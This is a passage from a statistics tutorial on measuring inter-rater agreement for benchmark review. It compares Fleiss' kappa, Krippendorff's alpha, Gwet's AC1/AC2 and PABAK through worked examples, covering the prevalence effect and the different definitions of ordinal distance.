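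Differences in reviewers' strictness matter less to the choice of coefficient when the panel is larger. In the ten-item example, suppose the reviewers accept eight, seven and five items. Conger's 1980 version of Cohen's kappa for more than two people uses each reviewer's own acceptance rate and gives 0.57, compared with 0.55 for Fleiss' kappa. Artstein and Poesio show that the difference between the two estimates of chance agreement shrinks as the panel grows. In their study with 18 annotators, the two approaches never differed beyond the third decimal place.

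### Fleiss's psychiatric example

In Fleiss's data on 30 psychiatric patients, patient 8 received two diagnoses of depression, three of schizophrenia and one of neurosis. The two depression diagnoses form one matching pair and the three schizophrenia diagnoses form three, out of 15 possible pairs, so agreement on this patient is 4/15, or about 0.27. Patient 2 received three diagnoses of personality disorder and three of "other", which form six matching pairs, so agreement is 0.40. All six diagnoses matched for only five of the 30 patients.

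The overall kappa is 0.43, according to Gamer, whose R function for Fleiss' kappa uses these data as its example. It also calculates a separate kappa for each diagnosis, treating it as a yes-or-no question against all the others:

| Diagnosis | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Depression | 0.245 |
| Personality disorder | 0.245 |
| Schizophrenia | 0.520 |
| Neurosis | 0.471 |
| Other | 0.566 |

The overall kappa is an average of these five, weighted by each category's share of the ratings multiplied by the share in all other categories. Psychiatrists agreed far better on schizophrenia than on depression, which the overall 0.43 does not show. The same breakdown is useful when benchmark reviewers choose between accept, revise and reject, since they may agree on which questions to reject but not on which to revise. With accept-or-reject votes, the breakdown adds nothing, because both categories have the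 same kappa as the whole.

The columns in *diagnoses*, the R version of Fleiss's data, can mislead anyone who reuses it. The six columns are labelled "rater1" to "rater6", but the psychiatrists changed from patient to patient, so no column belongs to one of them. *Inter-rate reliability methods*, an online R tutorial, prints the rows for the first ten patients, and in each row the diagnoses are sorted by category number, from depression (1) to "other" (5). Sorting puts identical diagnoses side by side, so neighbouring columns match more often than two psychiatrists picked at random would.

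The tutorial reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.651 for the first two columns and a Fleiss' kappa of 0.534 for the first three. Gamer reports 0.489 for the first four. The decline towards 0.43 probably reflects the sorting, not any change in the psychiatrists. Gamer also reports 0.442 for Conger's version on all six columns, but that version uses column totals, and no column here holds the ratings of one actual person. Only the Fleiss' kappa for all six columns is unaffected by the sorting, because it ignores the order within each row.

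In 1979, Fleiss and two colleagues corrected the standard errors in Fleiss's paper on kappa, but not kappa itself. Gwet shows that even the corrected formula is suitable only for testing whether agreement is zero.

### Why grades need another statistic

When reviewers assign grades, Fleiss' kappa counts a disagreement between 4 and 5 as heavily as one between 1 and 5. For the grades in the six-item example, observed agreement is 6/18 = 0.33 and chance agreement is 0.25, so Fleiss' kappa is only 0.11, although most of the disagreements were by one grade.

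Fleiss' kappa uses only the number of reviewers in each category, so renaming the categories cannot change the result. If every 4 in that example becomes a 1 and every 1 becomes a 4, the grades for item 1 change from 5, 4 and 5 to 5, 1 and 5, and the grades for item 6 become 5, 5 and 1. Reviewers who were nearly unanimous about two good questions are now at opposite ends of the scale, but kappa is still 0.11.

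An example in the Stata manual shows how much the distance between categories matters. Two radiologists classified 85 breast X-rays as normal, benign, suspicious or cancer. Kappa is 0.47 if every disagreement counts equally, 0.57 if a disagreement counts in proportion to the number of steps between the two categories, and 0.67 if it counts in proportion to the square of that number. According to the manual, the squared version probably makes the categories too alike for this purpose. These weighted forms of Cohen's kappa compare two raters, so a panel of three or more needs Krippendorff's alpha to give similar credit for near misses.

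## When reviewers accept almost every item

In the previous section's ten-item example, the reviewers' votes matched in 80% of pairs and Fleiss' kappa was 0.55. Another panel's votes can match just as often and give a kappa below zero. Suppose three reviewers vote on ten items. All three accept seven of them, and on each of the other three items only one reviewer votes to reject.

| | Earlier panel | New panel |
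|---|---|---|
| Items all three accept | 5 | 7 |
| Split items | 3 | 3 |
| Items all three reject | 2 | 0 |
| Observed agreement | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Accept share | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| Chance agreement | 0.56 | 0.82 |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.55 | −0.11 |

The new panel cast 27 of its 30 votes to accept. Chance agreement is therefore 0.82, the same as for the two reviewers in the first section who accepted 90% of items without reading them. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = −0.11.

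Both panels disagreed in 20% of pairs. Random voters with the same accept shares would disagree in 44% of pairs for the earlier panel and 18% for the new one, so the new panel did slightly worse than chance. Statisticians call this the prevalence effect because it depends on how common each category is.

When one member of the earlier panel rejected an item, another member picked at random had also rejected it 70% of the time. The new panel's three reject votes fell on three different items, so no two reviewers rejected the same one. The new reviewers may all be competent, but their votes provide no evidence that they recognise the same faults.

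Krippendorff's alpha has the same problem. *Multi-Label Agreement* (Menzner and Leidner, 2026) shows that when no votes are missing, alpha differs from Fleiss' kappa only in that it multiplies chance disagreement by n/(n − 1), where n is the total number of votes. With 30 votes, alpha for the new panel is −0.07.

The problem also affects graded ratings. In *How Robust Are Multirater Interrater Reliability Indices to Changes in Frequency Distribution?*, Quarfoot and Levine (2016) invent three teams that each guess the years of experience of seven pilots. One team agrees on six of the seven pilots, and 20 of its 21 guesses are the same number. Another team disagrees about every pilot. Versions of Fleiss' kappa and alpha that give credit for near misses rank the team that disagrees about every pilot highest and the team that agrees on six lowest.

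Benchmark builders often have this problem because they remove weak candidates before the experts see them. *MTBBench* (2025), a set of questions about cancer cases, went to outside experts only after several rounds of internal auditing. OmniVCBench's annotators, by contrast, voted on the whole pool of candidates and unanimously rejected about one in six, which made a high kappa possible.

### AC1, AC2 and PABAK

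Kappa and alpha estimate chance agreement as if reviewers accepted items at random at the panel's overall rate. Other coefficients use the same general formula with a different estimate of chance agreement.

PABAK, the prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa, treats a random vote as the toss of a fair coin. Chance agreement is always 0.5, and the formula reduces to:

PABAK = 2 × observed agreement − 1

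Both panels above have a PABAK of 0.60. PABAK depends only on observed agreement, so it gives no information beyond the percentage agreement. With q categories, chance agreement is fixed at 1/q, and the coefficient is usually called Brennan–Prediger.

The statistician Kilem Gwet presented AC1 in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (2008). For accept-or-reject votes with accept share p:

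AC1 chance agreement = 2p(1 − p)

For the new panel, chance agreement is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, and AC1 is (0.80 − 0.18) / (1 − 0.18) = 0.76. AC1 for the earlier panel is 0.64, so AC1 ranks the two panels in the opposite order from kappa.

The formula can be read as 0.5 × 4p(1 − p), where 4p(1 − p) estimates the share of votes that are guesses and 0.5 is the chance that two guesses match. The estimated share is 1 when votes divide evenly and 0 when they are all the same. For the new panel it is 0.36, which gives 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.18.

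Menzner and Leidner point out that, for accept-or-reject votes, chance agreement in AC1 is one minus chance agreement in Fleiss' kappa. As the accept share approaches 100%, chance agreement rises towards 1 for kappa and falls towards 0 for AC1. The two coefficients are equal only when half the votes are to accept, and PABAK then equals them too.

With q categories, AC1's chance agreement is the sum of share × (1 − share) over the categories, divided by q − 1. AC2 extends this to grades by giving partial credit for near misses. Each pair of categories gets a weight from 0 to 1, with 1 for identical grades. In the version set out by Gwet (2015), in *On Krippendorff's Alpha Coefficient*, T is the sum of the weights over all q × q combinations:

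AC2 chance agreement = T / [q(q − 1)] × sum of share × (1 − share)

Without partial credit, T equals q and AC2 becomes AC1. For the 1 to 5 grades in the six-item example, suppose the weight for two grades that differ by d is 1 − d²/16. Observed agreement is then 0.94, chance agreement is 0.70 and AC2 is 0.79.

### Ninety percent agreement and a kappa of −0.011

In *BanTMedQA*, Ahmed, Sayeedi and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from 2,000 medical questions that people in Bangladesh had posted on Facebook. Ten doctors wrote the answers. Two doctors other than the author voted on each answer, choosing "agree" if it was medically correct and sufficiently complete, and "disagree" otherwise. Of these votes, 95% were "agree", which in effect meant accepting the item. The last column below shows the average result if two people each accepted 95% of items at random.

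| | Reported | Random votes at the same rate |
|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 1,804 | 1,805 |
| One accepts, one rejects | 192 | 190 |
| Both reject | 4 | 5 |
| Observed agreement | 0.904 | 0.905 |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.011 | 0 |
| AC1 | 0.894 | 0.895 |
| PABAK | 0.808 | 0.810 |

The two columns are almost identical. The second reviewer rejected 4% of the answers that the first had rejected and 5% of those that the first had accepted, so one doctor's rejection did not help predict the other's. AC1 and PABAK look high, but reviewers who rejected answers at random at the same rates would have scored about the same.

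Ahmed and colleagues call kappa uninformative here because of the skew, although they also write that they "do not claim high chance-corrected agreement". The skew alone did not force kappa to zero. If the two reviewers had agreed on 50 of the 100 answers each rejected, observed agreement would have been 0.95 and kappa 0.47, while AC1 would have risen only from 0.894 to 0.945. The 95% interval for kappa, −0.050 to 0.029, is also narrow enough to rule out even modest agreement about which answers were bad.

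The instructions may be part of the reason. They told reviewers to accept an answer only if they would be comfortable giving it themselves, and two competent doctors can differ on that. Another possible reason is that few answers had real faults and many of the rejections were mistakes.

In a smaller check from the same project, kappa really is uninformative. Two annotators judged whether 500 machine-rewritten questions kept their original meaning. Each flagged five questions, with none in common, so agreement was 98% and kappa was −0.010. If they had shared just one flag, kappa would have been 0.19. The reported interval, −0.016 to −0.004, is too narrow to reflect this sensitivity. The number of reject votes matters as well as their share, and ten are too few to support a conclusion, while 200 can be enough.

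High agreement does produce a high kappa when the categories are closer in size. Ahmed and colleagues also had three language models sort the questions into those based on a patient's story (56%) and direct questions (44%). All three models agreed on 94.2% of the questions, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.92.

MTBBench is a useful comparison because its ratings were also lopsided. Ten experts sorted 45 questions into three categories: good as written, in need of minor rewording, or inappropriate. On average, their ratings matched in 94% of pairs. Fleiss' kappa and alpha were both 0.79, and AC1 and PABAK were both 0.91. MTBBench does not report how often the experts used each category, but the figures imply that a little over 80% of ratings fell in a single category.

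AC1 is therefore about the same for MTBBench (0.91) and BanTMedQA (0.894), but kappa differs widely. It is 0.79 for MTBBench, whose experts largely agreed on which questions needed work, and −0.011 for BanTMedQA, whose doctors did not agree on which answers to reject.

### The dispute over chance agreement

Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described the prevalence effect as a paradox in *High agreement but low kappa* (1990). They also described a second paradox, in which Cohen's kappa can rise when two reviewers accept at different rates, as in the strict-reviewer example. *Liberal-Conservative Hierarchies of Reliability Estimators* (2024) reports that complaints about such results, mostly aimed at Cohen's kappa and alpha, have grown since 2013.

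Gwet attributes the problem to how kappa estimates chance agreement. Kappa uses all the ratings, as if reviewers had guessed on every item, when at most a small portion of the ratings can be guesses. Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017) go further in *High Agreement and High Prevalence* and conclude that adopting AC1 would "always be appropriate".

The best evidence on this side is a simulation by Quarfoot and Levine in which eight raters scored 100 units on a nine-point scale. The first rater's scores came from one of six distributions, some balanced and some very skewed, and the other raters' scores scattered around the first rater's in a fixed pattern. This changed the mix of units while keeping the raters equally close to one another. For one pattern of close agreement, alpha ranged from 0.43 to 0.94 depending on the mix, while AC2 ranged only from 0.87 to 0.92.

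Menzner and Leidner found something similar for yes-or-no labels, with simulated annotators who made the wrong choice 10% of the time.

| Share of labels that are truly "yes" | Fleiss-type kappa | AC1 | PABAK |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| 80% | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.64 |

Their formulas give a kappa of only 0.25 when 95% of labels are truly "yes". Equally careful reviewers can therefore get very different kappas, so a low kappa does not show that the reviewers were careless. Kappas also can't be compared between pools with different shares of bad items. AC1 has the same problem to a lesser degree, since it rises with the skew even when the reviewers are no more accurate.

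Krippendorff takes the opposing view. He interprets an alpha of zero as meaning that observers either cannot distinguish among the units or are assigning values at random. A panel that accepts everything has not shown that it can tell good items from bad ones. He also argues that ratings with little variation carry little information about reliability, much as a small sample gives a statistical test little power.

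*Do Not Force Agreement* (2016), a reply to Krippendorff, objects that this redefines reliability, which many scholars take to mean agreement between coders, and that Krippendorff once treated the two terms as synonyms. The objection is fair as a point about terminology. Reviewers who accept 95% of items do agree most of the time, and the observed agreement already measures that without any correction.

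A simulation by Menzner and Leidner also supports critics of AC1. Its annotators ignored the items and chose "yes" at random 80% of the time. The Fleiss-type kappa was about 0, but AC1 averaged 0.53 and PABAK 0.36. When the random choices were split evenly between "yes" and "no", all three were near 0. Menzner and Leidner cite a 2023 paper by Werner Vach and Oke Gerke, who argue that switching from kappa to AC1 changes the underlying model instead of repairing the estimate.

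This seems to contradict Quarfoot and Levine, whose random raters scored close to zero on every coefficient, but the two simulations define random rating differently. Quarfoot and Levine's random raters used all nine scores equally often, which is roughly the definition of chance in AC1, AC2 and PABAK. Menzner and Leidner's favoured the common answer, which matches kappa's definition.

The choice of coefficient therefore depends partly on how careless reviewers would behave. Reviewers who hurry through benchmark items that have already passed several checks will probably accept nearly all of them, rather than toss a coin for each. If they do, kappa and alpha will be near zero, while AC1 and PABAK will be high. Expert review is meant to catch bad items, so a benchmark paper can report AC1 beside kappa but should not replace kappa with it.

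AC1's stability is also less of an advantage than it looks. Menzner and Leidner cite simulations from 2022 in which AC1 often varied less from sample to sample than kappa did. Part of this stability may arise because AC1 can take only a narrow range of values when votes are lopsided. Menzner and Leidner give a method for finding the lowest observed agreement possible for a given share of accept votes. With 95% of votes to accept, two reviewers must match on at least 90% of items, so AC1 for BanTMedQA could not have been below 0.89. The invented panel with three reject votes scored 0.76, the lowest AC1 possible with that many reject votes, because the votes were spread across as many items as possible.

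### Reporting lopsided votes

When most votes are to accept, a builder should publish observed agreement, the accept share, at least two coefficients, and how many items received each number of accept votes. For the invented panel, this takes two sentences: "All three reviewers accepted seven items, and two of three accepted the other three. Observed agreement was 0.80, the accept share 0.90, Fleiss' kappa −0.11 and AC1 0.76." A reader can calculate any other coefficient from the counts. Ahmed and colleagues published their counts, so readers can tell that their reviewers rejected different answers.

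Menzner and Leidner, like Artstein and Poesio, recommend choosing the main coefficient in advance and treat the others as checks on how much the choice matters. When votes are lopsided, a builder who calculates several coefficients and reports the highest will nearly always report AC1.

A paper that reports AC1 without kappa leaves readers to work out kappa themselves. *A Multi-Domain Adaptation Benchmark for Video Grounding in VLMs* (Otsubo, Fujii and colleagues, 2026) uses AC1 for its quality checks because annotators had marked most of the material "acceptable". It reports 91% agreement and an AC1 of 0.879 overall, but neither kappa nor the share marked acceptable.

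If the annotators had only two options, a reader can calculate both Fleiss' kappa and the share of ratings that were "acceptable". For the surgical videos, agreement was 83% and AC1 was 0.782, so AC1's chance agreement must be (0.83 − 0.782) / (1 − 0.782) = 0.22. Chance agreement for Fleiss' kappa is one minus that, or 0.78, which gives a kappa of about 0.23 and an acceptable share of about 87%. Because the published percentage is rounded, the true kappa could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.3. Otsubo and colleagues interpret their AC1 values using labels written for kappa, which is discussed under "Judging whether the agreement is high enough".

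When reviewers use a checklist of faults, a benchmark builder could raise AC1 just by adding faults that no item has. In an example from Menzner and Leidner, three annotators marked four news sentences for 31 kinds of bias, 20 of which were never used. Removing the unused kinds lowered AC1 from 0.90 to 0.65 and PABAK from 0.83 to 0.52, while the Fleiss-type coefficient stayed at 0.23. Menzner and Leidner advise fixing the list in advance and keeping all of it, provided that annotators considered every entry.

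### Giving reviewers something to reject

Better reporting cannot make up for votes that contain too little evidence, so reviewers need to see enough doubtful or defective items. The next table starts from the panel with a kappa of −0.11 and replaces some of its unanimously accepted items with items that all three reviewers reject. The three split items don't change, so observed agreement is 0.80 in every row.

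| Items all three reject | Accept share | Fleiss' kappa | AC1 | PABAK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | −0.11 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

One shared rejection raises kappa by almost 0.5, and the coefficients converge as the votes become more balanced. If the reviewers had missed the defective items, kappa would have stayed low, and the builder would have had good reason to worry.

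The simplest way to get items that reviewers are likely to reject is to have experts review a sample of candidates before any filtering, or to mix in some that the filter discarded. A benchmark builder can also plant faults, for example by changing a correct answer key. The builder can then count how many planted faults the reviewers catch, which tests their accuracy as well as their agreement.

The planted faults should resemble those in real candidates. Any reviewer will reject a question with a blank answer, so ten of those would produce a high kappa without showing whether reviewers agree about subtler errors. The mixed set also has a higher share of bad items than the real pool, and its kappa reflects that. The builder should therefore report how many items were planted and give separate results for the ordinary candidates.

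Quarfoot and Levine provide some indirect support for including varied items. Eight experts, including mathematicians and teachers, rated 12 high-school geometry problems for 14 traits on a scale from 1 to 9. The researchers had chosen the problems to cover a wide range of difficulty, without considering the other 13 traits. The five agreement coefficients they calculated were close together for difficulty but ranged from 0.11 to 0.74 for authenticity, where the ratings were heavily skewed.

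With only 12 problems, these values often have standard errors around 0.2. The study also planted no defects, so it shows that the coefficients agree when ratings are spread out, but not that planting defects produces a trustworthy kappa. It does suggest that builders who ask separate questions about clarity, correctness and completeness need some unclear items, some with wrong answers and some with incomplete ones. Variety on one criterion may leave ratings on the others lopsided.

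## Calculating Krippendorff's alpha for graded ratings

Fleiss' kappa treats a 4 against a 5 as no better than a 1 against a 5, which makes it a poor choice for graded reviews. Krippendorff's alpha measures how far apart the grades are:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

Observed disagreement is the average difference between two ratings of the same item. Expected disagreement is the average difference between any two ratings in the data, whichever items they belong to. As with kappa, perfect agreement gives 1. Alpha is 0 when two ratings of the same item are, on average, as far apart as two ratings picked at random.

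A difference function gives each pair of ratings a number, and alpha is calculated from averages of these numbers. For unordered categories, the function is 0 when two ratings match and 1 when they don't, which gives nominal alpha. For grades, it should be larger for ratings of 1 and 5 than for ratings of 4 and 5, and several functions do this.

### Counting the pairs

Krippendorff works through an example in which four people rate 12 items from 1 to 5. Seven of the 48 possible ratings are missing.

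| Item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 | – | – | – |
| Reviewer B | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 5 | – | 3 |
| Reviewer C | – | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 1 | – |
| Reviewer D | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 1 | – |

Only reviewer B rated item 12, so that 3 cannot be paired with another rating and is excluded. The other 40 ratings are pairable, so n = 40.

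The next step is to list the pairs of grades within each item, in both directions. Item 2 has the grades 2, 2, 3 and 2, which make 12 pairs: six of 2 with 2, three of 2 with 3, and three of 3 with 2. Each pair has a weight of 1/(number of ratings of that item − 1), which is 1/3 here. Item 2 therefore adds 2 to the count for 2 with 2, and 1 each to the counts for 2 with 3 and 3 with 2. These add up to 4, the number of ratings the item received.

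This weighting makes each rating count once, so item 11, with two ratings, adds 2 to the total, and item 1, with three ratings, adds 3. Without it, an item with four ratings would count six times as much as an item with two, because it contributes 12 pairs instead of 2.

Adding up all the items gives a table that Krippendorff calls the coincidence matrix:

| Grade | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
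| 1 | 7 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 9 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 10 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 13 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 8 | 0.33 | 0 | 10 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 9 | 13 | 10 | 5 | 3 | 40 |

The diagonal cells count matching pairs, and the other cells count mismatched pairs. The totals show how often the reviewers used each grade, excluding the lone 3 for item 12. The matching pairs sum to 32 and the mismatched pairs to 8, so nominal observed disagreement is 8/40 = 0.20.

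Expected disagreement is the chance that two of the 40 ratings, drawn at random without replacement, have different grades. It depends only on how many times each grade was given. The chance of drawing a 1 and then a 2 is 9/40 × 13/39 = 0.075. Adding the chances for every ordered pair of different grades gives 0.779. Nominal alpha is 1 − 0.20/0.779 = 0.743.

For graded ratings, each combination is multiplied by its difference before adding. Write o for the count in a cell of the matrix, n with a subscript for the totals, and d for the difference function:

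observed disagreement = sum of o(c, k) × d(c, k) / n

expected disagreement = sum of n_c × n_k × d(c, k) / [n(n − 1)]

Both sums run over all pairs of grades c and k in both directions.

### The distance between two grades

The obvious difference function for grades is the squared difference, so grades of 1 and 3 have a difference of 4, and grades of 1 and 5 have a difference of 16. This gives what Krippendorff calls interval alpha. It assumes that the steps on the scale are equal, which may not be true of a 1 to 5 quality scale.

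Krippendorff's ordinal function avoids the numerical values. The distance between two grades is half the number of ratings with each of them, plus all the ratings with grades in between. The function then squares the distance. In the example, there are nine 1s, thirteen 2s and ten 3s, so the distance between 1 and 3 is

9/2 + 13 + 10/2 = 22.5

and the disagreement counts 22.5² = 506.25. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026), which applies the function to scores from 0 to 10, writes it as the sum of all the counts from one grade to the other, minus half the counts of the two end grades. The result is the same.

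When all 40 ratings are sorted from lowest to highest, the nine 1s fill places 1 to 9, whose middle is 5, and the ten 3s fill places 23 to 32, whose middle is 27.5. The distance between the two grades is the difference between these middles, 27.5 − 5 = 22.5. Ordinal alpha is therefore interval alpha calculated with each grade replaced by its middle place, which is a convenient way to compute it in a spreadsheet.

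The distances for all five grades, before squaring, are:

| Grade | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 11 | 22.5 | 30 | 34 |
| 2 | 11 | 0 | 11.5 | 19 | 23 |
| 3 | 22.5 | 11.5 | 0 | 7.5 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 30 | 19 | 7.5 | 0 | 4 |
| 5 | 34 | 23 | 11.5 | 4 | 0 |

A step from 1 to 2 is nearly three times as long as a step from 4 to 5, because the reviewers gave many 1s and 2s but few 4s and 5s. A grade that nobody used adds nothing to the distances. Krippendorff shows this by inserting an unused rank between 4 and 5, which leaves every distance the same. Unused grades do affect interval alpha. If every 5 in the example were a 6, interval alpha would rise from 0.849 to 0.885, while ordinal alpha would stay at 0.815.

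### Three values from the same ratings

The three difference functions give these results for Krippendorff's example:

| Difference function | Observed disagreement | Expected disagreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal (match or not) | 0.20 | 0.779 | 0.743 |
| Ordinal (squared distance in line) | 47.3 | 256.1 | 0.815 |
| Interval (squared numerical difference) | 0.433 | 2.872 | 0.849 |

The disagreements are on different scales, so 47.3 and 0.20 are not comparable. Alpha depends only on the ratio between the two columns. Still, the choice of function determines whether alpha for these ratings falls above or below the conventional 0.800 cut-off.

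Ordinal and interval alpha are higher than nominal alpha because most of the disagreements are small, and nominal alpha counts all disagreements equally. When pairs are weighted as in the matrix, 75% of the mismatched pairs are one step apart, compared with 51% expected by chance.

Interval alpha is higher than ordinal alpha mainly because of the 5s. All three reviewers who rated item 10 gave it a 5, and no other item received a 5, so the 5s add to expected disagreement but not to observed disagreement. They account for 41% of expected disagreement in the interval version but only 28% in the ordinal version, because only a few 4s separate them from the lower grades when the ratings are ranked.

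Either interval or ordinal alpha can be higher. In the newspaper example from Hayes and Krippendorff, interval alpha is 0.757 and ordinal alpha is 0.760. Readers used the three lower ratings 42, 48 and 56 times, so the steps between those ratings are about equal under both the interval and ordinal definitions. If reviewers use every grade equally often, the two alphas are identical.

In Krippendorff's example, item 6 received the grades 1, 2, 3 and 4 and accounts for half of the observed disagreement in nominal alpha, 73% in ordinal alpha and 77% in interval alpha. In *krippendorffsalpha*, which describes an R package, Hughes (2021) suspected item 6 because its grades stood out, and recalculated alpha without it. Removing the item raises nominal alpha from 0.743 to 0.857 and ordinal alpha from 0.815 to 0.944. Benchmark builders can run the same check on questions that look suspect, but should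 still report alpha with those questions included, because the reviewers did disagree about them.

### When ordinal alpha is lower than nominal alpha

The difference between the versions is larger in the six-item example from the first section, where Fleiss' kappa for the grades is 0.11 and nominal alpha is 0.16. Nobody skipped an item, so each pair of ratings has the same weight and we don't need a matrix. Of the 18 pairs, six match, ten are one step apart and two are two steps apart, so the average squared difference is (10 × 1 + 2 × 4) / 18 = 1. For two grades drawn at random from all 18, the average squared difference is 3.58. Interval alpha is therefore 1 − 1/3.58 = 0.72, and ordinal alpha is 0.70.

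Hughes interprets interval alpha as an estimate of the share of variation in grades that comes from differences between items. This interpretation assumes that each grade is the item's own level plus a random error, and that both follow normal distributions. A value of 0.72 would mean that about 72% of the variation reflects the items and the rest comes from the reviewers.

*Rating Roulette* (2025), a study of how consistently language models grade text, says that ordinal distances often increase observed disagreement and so produce a lower alpha than nominal distances, which seems to conflict with these results. Observed disagreement does increase, from 0.20 to 47.3 in Krippendorff's example, but so does expected disagreement. The effect on alpha depends on whether reviewers' disagreements are smaller than chance would produce. According to Hayes and Krippendorff, alpha exceeds its nominal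 version when the disagreements fit the chosen scale.

Ordinal alpha can also be lower than nominal alpha. Swapping the 1s and 4s in the six-item example, as in the section on Fleiss' kappa, leaves nominal alpha at 0.16 but lowers ordinal alpha from 0.70 to 0.12. An ordinal alpha below nominal alpha may mean that some reviewers read the scale upside down, or that the categories are not in order.

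Three-way verdicts can also be ordered. *Rating Roulette* treats "first answer better", "tie" and "second answer better" as an ordinal scale with the tie in the middle, so a tie against a win counts as less disagreement than two opposite verdicts. Reject, revise and accept could be ordered the same way.

### Grades that crowd at the top

The ordinal function can give surprising weights when reviewers use some grades rarely. Suppose a panel rates candidates that have already passed several checks, and its 100 ratings are two 1s, three 2s, five 3s, forty 4s and fifty 5s.

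| Disagreement | Ordinal distance | Counts (ordinal) | Counts (interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 against 5 | 45 | 2,025 | 1 |
| 3 against 4 | 22.5 | 506 | 1 |
| 1 against 4 | 29 | 841 | 9 |
| 1 against 3 | 6.5 | 42 | 4 |

Two reviewers who give an item a 4 and a 5 probably agree that it belongs in the benchmark, while two who give it a 1 and a 4 disagree about whether it is usable. Ordinal alpha nevertheless weights the first disagreement more than twice as heavily as the second, whereas interval alpha weights the second nine times as heavily as the first.

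The ordinal function uses the number of ratings between two grades as a substitute for the difference in quality. That is reasonable if reviewers are ranking items, since moving past 45 others is a large change in rank. It is less reasonable if the written criteria define a 1 as unusable and a 4 as good. If the criteria describe each grade and most grades are high, a benchmark builder can also calculate interval alpha and publish the number of ratings at each grade. A large gap between ordinal and interval alpha usually means that the ratings are concentrated in one part of the scale.

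### Different formulas with the same name

Many papers report "ordinal alpha" without giving the difference function, and those that give it do not all use Krippendorff's.

For *L2-Bench*, a benchmark of language-teaching tasks, Edgell, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) had 221 practitioners rate 474 items on two five-point scales, with about three ratings per item. They define the ordinal distance as the plain difference between the grades, so 1 and 5 are 4 apart. Krippendorff's formula squares the distance, but it is unclear from their definition whether they do too. On Krippendorff's example, their method gives 0.800 without squaring and 0.849 with it, which is the interval alpha.

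In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians rated 200 examination questions as easy, medium or hard. The team coded these ratings as 0, 1 and 2 and squared the differences, so easy against hard counts four times as much as easy against medium. They state that this squared difference is not the standard ordinal distance, which depends on how often raters use each category. Alpha was 0.208.

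That difference could matter for their data. Of the full set of 3,800 questions, 1,802 had an average difficulty near the easy end and only 160 near the hard end. If 60% of the ratings were easy, 30% medium and 10% hard, the standard ordinal function would weight a disagreement between easy and medium about five times as heavily as one between medium and hard, while the squared numerical difference would weight them equally.

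Hughes lists the squared numerical difference as the distance for ordinal data and notes that neighbouring ranks are equally far apart. Interval alpha uses the same distance.

Gwet objects that Krippendorff's ordinal function depends on the sample, so the same disagreement, such as 3 against 4, can count differently in two batches of reviews. He also finds such weights hard to interpret and says they make the standard error harder to calculate. His replacement counts the pairs of grades that can be formed from the two ratings and any grades between them. Ratings of 1 and 3 give three pairs (1–2, 1–3 and 2–3), so the disagreement counts 3. Disagreements of one, two, three and four steps count 1, 3, 6 and 10, compared with 1, 4, 9 and 16 for the squared difference. Gwet (2026) calls these weights "ordinal" in *Weighted Chance-corrected Agreement Coefficients*, the guide to the R package irrCAC,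 so two R users who both choose an ordinal alpha can get different numbers from the same data if only one of them uses Gwet's weights.

Gwet's weights are easier to compare across batches, which helps a builder who reviews candidates in stages. But they count every one-step disagreement the same wherever it falls on the scale, an assumption that Krippendorff's function avoids.

The table applies each definition to the two sets of ratings used above.

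| Difference function | Krippendorff's 12 items | Six-item example |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 0.743 | 0.16 |
| Plain difference | 0.800 | 0.48 |
| Gwet's ordinal weights | 0.834 | 0.65 |
| Krippendorff's ordinal function | 0.815 | 0.70 |
| Squared difference (interval) | 0.849 | 0.72 |

A paper could report any of the last four values as ordinal alpha. They are fairly close for Krippendorff's items but range from 0.48 to 0.72 for the six-item example. No fixed correction converts one to another, because Gwet's weights give a higher value than Krippendorff's function in one column and a lower value in the other.

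The plain difference gives the lowest value of the four in both columns. Large differences are more common among random pairs than among ratings of the same item, so squaring increases expected disagreement more than observed disagreement. Hughes tested absolute differences in place of squared ones and calls the result "disastrous" because the estimate of alpha was much too low. Hughes is treating the squared version as the target here. A builder could defend the plain difference as a way to count disagreements, but should not compare the result with values from the squared version.

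Edgell and colleagues also report Cronbach's alpha, which measures whether reviewers' grades rise and fall together and ignores a constant gap between them. If one reviewer grades four items 2, 3, 4 and 5 and another grades them 1, 2, 3 and 4, Cronbach's alpha is 1 because the gap is always one point. Krippendorff's interval alpha is 0.71 because it counts that gap as disagreement.

This kind of gap is common. Edgell and colleagues estimate that 27% of the variation in their authenticity ratings, and 33% in their ratings of the marking criteria, came from some practitioners being consistently stricter than others. They report that agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was not strong, and suggest this was partly because each item had few ratings. Few ratings make alpha less precise but do not systematically lower it, so differences in strictness are the more likely explanation. If a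 benchmark admits items at a fixed grade, these differences are real disagreement, just as they are with votes.

A paper that reports alpha for graded ratings should give the difference function as a formula, or name the software and the option chosen, because "Krippendorff's alpha (ordinal)" is not enough for a reader to reproduce the number.

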